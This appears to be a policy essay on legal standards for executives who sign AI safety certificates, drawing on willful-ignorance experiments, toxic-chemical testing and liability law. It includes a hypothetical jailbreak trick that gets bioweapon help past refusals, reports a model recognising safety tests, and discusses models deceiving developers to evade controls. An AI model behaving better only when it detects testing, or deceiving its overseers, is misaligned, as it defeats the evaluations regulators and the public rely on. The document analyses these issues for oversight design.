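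In the original example, the signatory had no choice of tests. In practice, the company often chooses, and it may prefer tests that reveal little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz find in *Test Design* that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. A signatory who sees only a pass mark learns less than one who sees the full results, which show how close the system came to failing, and she has fewer awkward details to explain later.

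Most people also dislike a small chance of prison more than its expected harm would suggest. This fear should make a signatory test more under the negligent standard, and refuse to sign more often when tests are unreliable or courts unpredictable. It would not make her test under the knowing standard if she felt sure that ignorance protected her.

Finally, a signatory may care whether the system hurts anyone. Suppose that releasing a flawed system would trouble her as much as losing C, even if nobody blamed her. Under the knowing standard, signing untested then yields 20 − 0.1 × C. If C is more than 30, she tests even without any threat of punishment. But this assumes that, before testing, a 10% chance of a flaw troubles her a tenth as much as a known flaw would. It may trouble her less, because someone who avoids learning about a danger may also be avoiding the guilt.

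## Evidence on deliberate ignorance

In experiments, many people avoid learning whether they are about to harm someone, even when the information is free and nobody can sue them. The evidence about companies is harder to interpret, because a company that doesn't test a product may be avoiding liability or just saving money.

### The hidden payoff

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with a simple game. One player chooses between two options, and a second player has to accept the result:

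| | Chooser gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 |

When choosers could see all the payoffs, 74% picked B, giving up a dollar so that the other player got four dollars more.

In another version, the chooser's payoffs were the same, but a coin toss had already decided whether to swap the other player's. After a swap, A gave the other player $5 and B gave $1, so A was better for both. The chooser could click a button, for free, to see whether the payoffs had been swapped. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without looking. When the payoffs had not been swapped, only 37% picked B.

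A player who preferred the fair result had good reason to click and see the other player's payoffs. She could then pick B if their interests conflicted, and keep the extra dollar with a clear conscience if they didn't. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, break down the choices players made when interests conflicted. Three-quarters of those who looked picked B, about the same share as when everyone could see the payoffs. Everyone who didn't look picked A. This suggests that about half of the people who would have been fair if shown the payoffs took the extra dollar when they could avoid seeing them.

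Larson and Capra tested whether some players had stayed ignorant only because they couldn't be bothered to click. They replaced the button with two folders that took equal effort to open, one that revealed the other player's payoffs and one that didn't. Players collected their money from envelopes so that even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. Still, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and the share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. The experiment was small, with 54 students, half of whom only received money. Unlike in the original experiment, most of those who looked and found a conflict chose selfishly anyway.

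*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in games of this kind. 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Being able to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop in the original experiment.

The share of people who avoid looking ranged from 16% to 73% in the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua could obtain figures. Time pressure increases the share, and showing players the information by default reduces it. Some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money, while studies in Norway have found no effect. Inattention may also explain a sizeable part of the ignorance, so the 40% figure probably includes people who were not avoiding the information.

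The effect of defaults is the most useful of these findings for safety certificates. An executive who has to request the failed tests may never do so, but would have to make an effort to avoid learning about them if they arrived automatically.

### From students to signatories

Most of these studies used university students, and others recruited people online. The choosers were anonymous, had no professional duty to look, and usually stood to gain only a dollar or so. A chief engineer should be more likely to look, because she has training, a reputation and colleagues who may ask why she didn't read the report. But she could lose a product launch or her job over bad news, and her company may filter it out before it reaches her. We therefore cannot infer from these games what share of signatories would avoid a test result, or even whether it would be above or below 40%.

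The games are better evidence about motive. Nobody in them faced legal liability, so the people who deliberately avoided the information must have had some other reason. Vu and colleagues found evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. A law that punishes only knowing falsehood would add a legal reason for ignorance to the psychological one that some signatories already have. The games also suggest that a possible flaw may trouble some signatories much less than the worked model assumed, as long as they don't investigate it.

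### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as knowing?

Observers partly accept ignorance as an excuse. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014), a third player saw what the chooser had done and could punish the chooser. When the result was unfair, third players gave less punishment to choosers who hadn't looked than to those who had looked and gone ahead. Otherwise, they gave more punishment to those who hadn't looked. They seem to have thought not looking was wrong in itself, but less wrong than knowingly causing harm.

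Jurors may likewise be more lenient, after a disaster, with an executive who never read the test report than with one who read it and signed, even if the statute treats the two alike. But third players were willing to punish ignorance that did no harm, which suggests that people might support a licensing board that disciplines an engineer for skipping a check even when nothing has collapsed.

Whether the leniency is deserved is a question for moral philosophy. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) point out in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* that deliberate ignorance is a problem for both philosophical and legal accounts of responsibility, because it is unclear whether to treat it like ordinary ignorance.

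David Luban, a legal philosopher, distinguished foxes from ostriches in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999). A fox intends to do something wrong and arranges not to know the details so he can deny responsibility later. He is at least as bad as someone who acts knowingly, because his ignorance is part of the plan. Pentalpha's president, who hid from the attorney that the fryer was a copy, looks like a fox. An ostrich avoids the truth because she finds it hard to face. For Luban, her blame depends partly on what she would have done if she had known, so an executive who would have stopped the release is less culpable than one who would have signed anyway.

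This test is hard to apply because the ostrich has arranged never to face the choice. She may sincerely believe that she would have stopped the release, but neither she nor a court can check. It also seems odd to excuse her because she would have decided well, when she deliberately avoided having to decide.

Alexander Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) relies more on what the person did. Sarch argues that the law may treat an ignorant person as if she knew only when she is as culpable as someone who did know. That depends on how seriously she breached a duty to inform herself. Some people have good reasons for not asking. For example, a defence lawyer may avoid asking whether a client is guilty because the client is entitled to a full defence either way. An executive who ignores a one-page warning about a dangerous product has no such reason. A court can look at how strong the warning was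 and how easily she could have followed it up, without guessing what she would have done next.

Luban's fox is a problem for this approach. Suppose two executives receive the same warning and both leave the report unread. One, the ostrich, is frightened of what it says. The other, the fox, has decided to release the product whatever it says and wants to be able to deny knowing. Both have skipped the same easy check, but the fox seems worse. Sarch could reply that a bad motive makes the breach more serious. That is plausible, but the court would then have to investigate motives, which are nearly as hard to prove as what the ostrich would have done after reading the report.

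Luban's distinction describes blame better, but Sarch's approach is easier to turn into law. On both views, some people who avoid knowledge are less culpable than those who have it, so a statute that always treats the two groups alike will punish some people too harshly. Those people may still deserve a lesser penalty for failing to ask.

### Manufacturers that did not test

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argued that American injury law gave chemical manufacturers a reason not to test their products for long-term harm. Suppose a solvent gives some workers cancer twenty years after they use it. A worker who sues has to produce scientific evidence that the solvent can cause her disease. She will probably lose if nobody has studied the solvent, but a manufacturer's study that found tumours in rats would give her some initial evidence.

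Wagner called the first result "immunity for ignorance" and the second a "penalty for knowledge". Some states protected manufacturers whose testing had matched the best science of the time, but a manufacturer couldn't be sure that a jury would find its tests good enough. A manufacturer whose tests fell slightly short lost the protection and had supplied the evidence against itself. Companies that had disclosed weak accounting controls faced a similar problem when they later had to restate their accounts.

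The courts recognised a duty to test. But a worker who sued over a breach of that duty still had to prove that the solvent had harmed her, and she couldn't because the tests had not been done.

Wagner's main evidence was a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council estimated how many chemicals had no toxicity information at all:

| Type of chemical | Share with no toxicity information |
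|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds made a year | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 82% |

Companies had tested more in categories such as drugs and pesticides, where the law generally required tests before sale. Among the largely unregulated chemicals in the last three rows, those made in large quantities were no better studied than the rest, although more people had probably been exposed to them. More than a decade later, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that the simplest safety facts were still unavailable for most important chemicals in American commerce. (Congress gave regulators stronger powers to demand tests in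 2016, so these figures describe an older system.)

Wagner also looked at 43 little-studied chemicals. A chemical typically appeared in ten to a thousand times as many patents as toxicity studies, and the chemicals that appeared in the most patents had not been studied more. Of 195 studies of effects on humans, 95% had authors at universities or research institutes. But patents are a rough guide to investment, since they may mention a chemical only in passing. Wagner acknowledged that manufacturers might have paid for some of the academic studies or kept their own results private.

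This is good evidence of ignorance but weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits caused it. A study of whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million by the mid-1990s, customers rarely rewarded companies for doing one, and competitors could use the results for free. A company with no fear of lawsuits might have skipped the study too. Cost is a weaker explanation for skipping the most basic screening, which needed only one or two short laboratory tests.

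Some judges refused to let defendants benefit from missing evidence. In Elam v. Alcolac (1988), neighbours of a Missouri chemical plant blamed its emissions for their illnesses but could not show which chemicals they had breathed or how much. The company had agreed with the state to install monitors but never did, and it had not recorded repeated toxic releases. The Missouri Court of Appeals ruled for the neighbours despite large gaps in their proof, because the company's conduct had made that proof impossible. A manufacturer that relied on ignorance was therefore taking a risk, though the strategy usually worked.

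Wagner proposed making this less dependent on the judge. If a manufacturer had not done minimal tests, the court would presume that the product caused the plaintiff's illness, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. If it had done them, the plaintiff would have to prove that the product caused the illness. Thorough testing that found the product safe would protect the manufacturer from being sued.

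The weak point is that a manufacturer whose first test gives a worrying result has already met the minimum, and a second test might produce the evidence a plaintiff needs. Wagner conceded that market pressure, rather than the threat of lawsuits, would have to persuade it to test more thoroughly. Her later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), proposes requiring companies to disclose what they already know and to "rigorously investigate" the widespread harms they may be causing.

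*Willful Ignorance in Legal Contexts* (Dong, 2025) models people who can choose whether to find out if a task is illegal. If checking is always accurate, the right penalties can always produce the best behaviour for society. If it is sometimes wrong, there are cases in which people should check but no penalty will make them do so.

### Lawyers and unwritten reports

A company can also investigate a problem but keep the findings off paper. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods described how this happens after cyberattacks in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), based on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. The victim's cyber insurer often helps it find a lawyer, who hires the investigators. This is meant to bring the investigators' work under attorney–client privilege and related rules, which can keep it from people who sue the company. According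 to the interviews, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements in writing, and sometimes not to write a final report.

The lawyers have reason to worry. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a forensic firm's report on a breach that had exposed the data of about 100 million people. The court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report even if it had not expected lawsuits.

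The interviews don't show how often companies suppress written findings. Some caution about writing down early findings about an attack is reasonable, because they can be wrong. But when companies suppress written findings, their engineers may never get a clear list of what to fix, and insurers have trouble learning which protections work.

A signatory who hears about a flaw in a meeting and then signs a certificate denying it knowingly makes a false statement, but without a written record, prosecutors may be unable to prove what she heard. A duty to run tests solves this problem only if it also requires someone to record and keep the results.

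Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that companies insuring AI agents encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. They also want governments to clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from better incident data, though its competitors would too. Requiring a report after an accident would not by itself make a developer record a worrying test result before release.

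### AI developers

AI testing can be rushed for reasons other than avoiding legal liability. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, compared with months for some earlier ones. The people it interviewed blamed competition, and OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Pressure to release quickly can leave a signatory as uninformed as deliberate avoidance does, but removing the legal reward for ignorance would not remove that pressure.

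A dispute at Meta, an AI developer, is closer to the cyber cases, although it concerned research on teenagers' use of social media. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect certain messages in which Meta's lawyers advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said these were ordinary legal discussions and it had not deleted any findings.

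Neither account shows a developer skipping a test of an AI model to avoid liability. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a decision, because a test that was never run leaves no results and a lawyer's advice not to run it would normally be privileged.

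## Choosing a standard for AI safety certificates

Lawmakers designing a safety certificate for AI can borrow from four older fields.

| | New drug applications | Aircraft designs | Engineering plans | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | An official the company chooses | Company engineers acting for the FAA | A licensed engineer | The chief executive and finance chief |
| What they assert | The data are true, to the best of their knowledge | Particular data meet particular rules | They did or directed the work, and answer for it | The accounts are right as far as they know, and they have evaluated the controls |
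| Knowledge standard | Knowing | Knowing, for prison or a personal fine | Negligent or grossly negligent, depending on the state | Knowing for prison, disputed for civil penalties, no fault needed for repaying bonuses |
| Duty to inquire | None for the signatory personally | Examine the results | Direct the work and check it | Review the report and evaluate the controls |
| Sanction | Up to 5 years in prison | Prison, a fine or loss of the power to certify | Loss of licence, or a fine | Up to 20 years in prison, civil penalties, lost bonuses |
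| Recorded use | A few prosecutions for lying to the FDA, and 13 Park cases since 2000 that needed no false signature | One prosecution over the 737 MAX, ending in acquittal | Three certificates revoked over the Hyatt Regency | Fewer than two dozen SEC actions from 2020 to 2024 |

None of these signatories has to declare that a product is safe, and prosecutors who want a prison sentence for a false certificate generally have to prove that the signatory knew it was false. The fields differ most in how they treat carelessness. An engineering board can revoke the licence of someone who never suspected a problem, whereas the official who signs a drug application is protected if he sincerely believed the data. The fields also differ in what the signatory must do before signing, and the drug form requires the least.

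### Two dangerous answers in 400

Suppose testers at an AI developer try 400 times to get a new model to help make a biological weapon. The model refuses 398 times and gives dangerous help twice. The officer responsible for the release reads this result, does not order a follow-up, and certifies that the model's safeguards are adequate. After the release, outsiders discover that both failures came from the same trick, which works almost every time but which the testers had happened to try only twice.

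Even a 0.5% failure rate can be a problem, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.995^100). The true rate is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval from 400 trials runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%. An average can also hide a pattern like the trick. The officer therefore had good reasons to ask for more, although the result did not prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

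Under the knowing standard, a prosecutor would have to prove that she knew the safeguards were inadequate when she signed. Showing that she read the result would not be enough, because she may have thought that 2 in 400 was acceptable. The prosecutor would need something like a message in which she admitted that it wasn't. Wilful blindness probably doesn't apply either. It requires that she believed the safeguards were probably inadequate, and a court might not count failing to order a follow-up as a deliberate act.

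Under the reckless standard, the prosecutor must prove that she was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that the certificate was false. The test report is strong evidence of this, though she could reply that she thought the two answers were flukes. Much would then depend on what the testers told her and how long a follow-up would have taken. Ignoring a written recommendation to spend two more days on the problem looks reckless, but overlooking a figure on page 60 of an appendix may not.

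A licensing board applying the negligent standard would have to show that a careful officer would have ordered a follow-up and that the follow-up would have exposed the trick. Her honest belief would not help her. She would probably lose, because reading the two transcripts side by side might have been enough to expose it. If no ordinary follow-up would have found the trick, she would not be negligent in this sense, but a board with powers like Missouri's might still discipline her for skipping a check that was part of her job.

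The answer changes if the certificate covers only the tests:

| What she signs | Is she liable? |
|---|---|
| "The safeguards are adequate" | It depends on the standard |
| "We ran 400 trials, and the model gave dangerous help in two" | No, because it is true |
| "The model gave no dangerous help in testing" | Yes, under every standard |
| "I ordered a follow-up of every dangerous answer" | Yes, under every standard |

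If she describes the tests accurately, she is completely protected, even under strict liability, and the reader has to judge whether 2 in 400 is acceptable. That is an improvement if the reader is a regulator who can stop the release, but if the certificate is only filed away, nobody makes that judgement. The option in the last row is more promising, because she would have to follow up or tell a lie that prosecutors could easily prove.

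### Careful compared with whom?

To call the officer negligent, a board needs some idea of what careful developers do after a result like hers. A building code set the standard in the Hyatt Regency case, but no comparable code limits how many dangerous answers an AI model may give.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts can judge negligence without an industry standard, because they consider what was reasonable and not only what was customary. Their example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, the officer could not defend herself by showing that rival companies also ignore two failures in 400.

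Kierans and colleagues would also let courts use the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, as a yardstick. Under the framework, companies should measure and manage risks but may decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. It would therefore give a board more support for the claim that she should have investigated better than for the claim that 0.5% was too high.

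Writing a more exact standard requires agreement on what the certificate means. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, list questions that an audit of an AI system might have to answer. Under safety, they ask whether there is any possibility that the system may harm the user, and whether it halts properly when something goes wrong. An honest signatory could rarely rule out all possibility of harm. The question about halting suits a certificate much better, because testers can cause a failure and see what happens.

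Proposals differ on who should write the standard. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over their users' misuse. Fathom, where Ball was then a fellow, backed a similar California bill, SB 813, which stalled in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Such a scheme raises the stakes of each certificate. If a terrorist used the trick to misuse a certified developer's model, the victims might be unable to sue the developer.

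*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, proposes instead that the government set minimum standards and examine developers itself. New editions of the standards could not lower the margin of safety. Each developer's safety plan would have to state the thresholds at which the developer must respond, "expressed in terms of model behavior or evaluation results". If a plan said that any dangerous answer triggers an investigation, a board could discipline the officer for a breach without hearing experts argue about good practice.

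Such thresholds work only for dangers somebody foresaw. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the general problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early but leave people exposed if they wait. A negligence standard helps because it can cover dangers the written rules missed, and a board can apply it in light of what testers knew at the time.

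### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests may be misleading. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes said during such tests that it thought someone was testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

Suppose the model recognised 300 of the 400 trials as tests and refused in all of them. Both failures then came from the other 100 trials, so the rate that matters to the public is closer to 2% than 0.5%. If nobody told the officer this, she has not lied, and she may not have been reckless. Whether she was negligent depends on whether testers had a reasonable way to detect that the model recognised the tests, which will change as their methods improve. A certificate that describes only the tests is still true in this case. Lawmakers could make it more informative by requiring it to state how the testers checked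 for recognition and what they found.

Those choosing a standard should be careful about penalizing developers for what their tests find. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. The exclusion is sensible, because a developer that had to report an incident whenever such a test succeeded might stop running the test. It might also train the model until the deception no longer showed up, without knowing whether the tendency was gone or the model had learned to hide it.

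### Certificates that expire

A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Ball notes that developers change their models almost weekly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks. If an officer learns about the trick a month after signing, her certificate is now wrong even though she did not lie.

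Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. The officer's certificate might apply to one version of the model, with particular safeguards and no access to laboratory software. It would lapse if the company changed any of these or learned of a way around the safeguards. An automatic lapse is fairer than asking whether she should have foreseen the change. It also gives her less reason to hide a newly found way around the safeguards, because a lapse does not imply that she did anything wrong.

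Somebody has to notice when an assumption in the certificate fails. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. A legal duty to correct the certificate would still be necessary, since the officer may be the only person who connects a user's complaint with one of its assumptions.

### Knowledge spread across people and machines

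The officer in the example at least saw the result. In a large company, one AI agent may run the trials, another may summarise them, and a manager may turn the summary into a recommendation. The recommendation that reaches the officer may not mention the two dangerous answers.

Microsoft's safety framework shows how this could happen. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), executive officers or their delegates make the final decision about a model after receiving its capability assessments and a recommendation that sets out the case for deployment. The evaluators gave Microsoft 75% for clearly naming who is responsible for each risk, but the quoted procedure doesn't require anyone to send the officers the case against deployment. The European code of practice goes further. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises it as requiring companies to give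 the people responsible for risks the information and knowledge they need, as well as staff, money and computing power.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving every AI agent a unique identity, a tamper-evident record of its significant actions and a human owner. It insists that the owner's accountability must be genuine, because registering an owner achieves little if that person cannot follow what the agent does. ARI suggests a useful test of whether a supervisor can still assess AI output properly, given its speed and volume. Its blueprint would require developers to report what share of the output from automated AI research a human examined. A board could use the same figure to judge how much the officer could reasonably rely on an automated summary.

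Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure what a company knows when its knowledge is spread across people and software. The main idea is that a company is closer to knowing a fact if it can find the fact quickly and reliably. Each available way of checking gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = [1 ÷ (1 + T ÷ τ)] × (1 − e)

Here T is the expected time the check takes, τ is a reference time that suits the context, and e is the chance that the check misses the evidence, misreports it or fails to verify the answer. If these errors are independent, the chance that nothing goes wrong is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available check, and the law would treat the company as knowing any fact whose score passed a threshold.

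Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI search of the test logs would reveal the trick in an hour. Let the reference time be 24 hours and the three error rates 5%, 3% and 2%:

[1 ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 24)] × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.87

A manual search that took 30 days would score about 0.03 even if it never made a mistake. With a threshold of 0.8, only the company with the AI search would count as knowing about the trick.

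Perrier then matches the measure to legal standards:

| Legal standard | Roughly what the company did |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Ran a reliable check |
| Constructive knowledge (what it ought to have known) | Had a quick, reliable check available and didn't run it |
| Wilful blindness | Was aware of a high probability and deliberately avoided a cheap, reliable check |
| Recklessness | Relied on a check that its own records showed to be unreliable |
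| Negligence | Kept systems too poor to find important facts |

Under this approach, the developer had constructive knowledge of the trick. If a manager had told staff not to search the logs because of what they would probably find, the developer would have been wilfully blind.

The measure is useful because it estimates how easily the company could have found out, and search logs would provide evidence for this. But someone still has to use judgement to choose the reference time, because the formula doesn't determine it. Changing it from 24 hours to one would lower the score from 0.87 to 0.45. The measure also makes a company legally responsible for more facts when it buys better search tools. Perrier responds that a company with poor tools may be negligent, but this deters companies from keeping poor tools only if the law punishes negligence.

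Perrier also misapplies the formula in one example. A medical device company runs a reliable check and finds too many failures, and Perrier says this gives the claim that the device is safe a low score. The score should stay high, because the formula measures how good a check is, not what it finds. The paper's demonstration is also weak evidence, because it compares two imaginary companies on only four questions about 62 invented documents, and Perrier designed it to produce clear differences.

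Even a perfect version would measure the company's knowledge rather than the officer's. A licensing board could still reasonably use the figure as evidence that she should have asked for the search.

### Comparing the designs

The simplest design is a single standard for every penalty. A knowledge standard would probably let the officer who ignored the two answers escape punishment. A negligence standard with a prison sentence attached would cover her, but it would also threaten careful people whom a court might misjudge. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes personal certification for AI along with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. Lawmakers who follow its model should remember that the original Sarbanes-Oxley Act attaches different standards to different penalties.

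A graded design would reserve prison for knowing falsehood and use fines or a ban on signing for recklessness and negligence. Prosecutors would not charge the officer unless they found something like the incriminating message, but a board could stop her from certifying the next model. Since AI executives generally don't need a professional licence, lawmakers would have to create one or let an agency bar people from signing. They would also have to fund the agency, because the SEC's record on false certifications suggests that a lower standard changes little without enforcement.

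Some proposals would protect companies from claims of mere negligence. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would limit lawsuits over disasters if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The developer could keep that protection if a court decided that ignoring the two answers was careless but not reckless. A personal sanction for negligence would then matter more, because the company would have less reason to make its officers careful.

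A fixed duty to inquire addresses the problem earlier. The law could require someone to read the transcript of every dangerous answer, try variations on the request that produced it, and send the results to the officer, who would certify that this had happened. The rule would probably have exposed the trick. It works best with graded penalties, because a negligence standard can apply to an officer who follows the required steps but ignores a warning they don't cover.

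Legal protection for test records would reduce the fear that careful testing creates evidence for opponents. But a rule broad enough to keep the record of the 400 trials out of court would also hide the best evidence that the officer knew of the risk. ARI's rules for reports on automated AI research handle this better. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone, and those that corrected their own errors in good faith would be protected. A similar rule for safety certificates would let the officer report the two answers safely without excusing her for ignoring them.

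Brundage and colleagues similarly want legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and assessors to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. It would also exempt the material they give the government from public-records requests, which protects confidential information while leaving it available to regulators.

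Another option is to leave individuals out. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, so victims would not have to prove a defect. Strict liability gives a company a strong reason to investigate the two answers, but only up to the amount it can pay. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) reports that new AI liability policies have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, less than a tenth of the cost of a $1 billion disaster, and that some general policies began excluding generative AI in January 2026. The richest developers could cover some of the gap themselves. A smaller one faces the same threat of bankruptcy whether the damage is $5 billion or $500 billion, but personal sign-off would also put its officer's career at risk in either case.

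### Objections to personal liability

One objection is that companies will use the signatory as a scapegoat. Mark Forkner's lawyers said this had happened to him at Boeing. Cary Coglianese and Sierra Blazer, who proposed certification by aircraft manufacturers' chief executives, would reply that someone at the top should sign. That prevents a company from blaming a junior employee, but a chief executive may know too little to be guilty of anything. An officer who can stop the release and has direct access to the testers is probably a better choice. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audits would help, since they must examine whether the company has really empowered the senior staff responsible for its safety plan.

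Andrew Ng objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that developers cannot swear to requirements on which experts disagree. His objection suggests that honest people might refuse to sign. Changing the statement they sign solves much of this problem. An officer who cannot say that the safeguards are adequate can still say what the tests found, what she did about it and what remains uncertain. If she refuses to say even that, her refusal is useful information. There may also be too few outside assessors. Ema and colleagues identified a shortage of people able to conduct AI audits in 2023, and ARI says there is no healthy market for verification organizations today. Harsh penalties would make the shortage worse, so ARI would give assessors limited protection while government examiners do the same work. It would reduce that protection once the public depended on the assessors, because it thinks they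 should then answer for negligence.

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that personal liability would produce defensive paperwork, and Brundage and colleagues worry that audits, which they favour, could become a "checkbox exercise". Kierans and colleagues reply that good documentation lowers the legal risk for responsible developers and helps outsiders spot problems. But researchers they cite found that in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, people had overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while formally complying with the rules. More documents would not have fixed that. A short form for recording the worst test result and what the officer did about it would be harder to pad.

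The last objection is that good people will leave. Chamber of Progress similarly warned that SB 1047 would push innovation out of California. Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation rules in aviation have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, but they draw this lesson from history and do not measure the effect. Public companies still find chief executives willing to certify accounts under threat of prison. This is only mildly reassuring, because so few have faced charges, and a negligence rule that a board enforced would worry people more. Lawmakers can limit the effect by requiring signatures from one or two senior officers instead of every engineer. Those officers are usually well paid, and part of their pay could reasonably compensate them for the risk.
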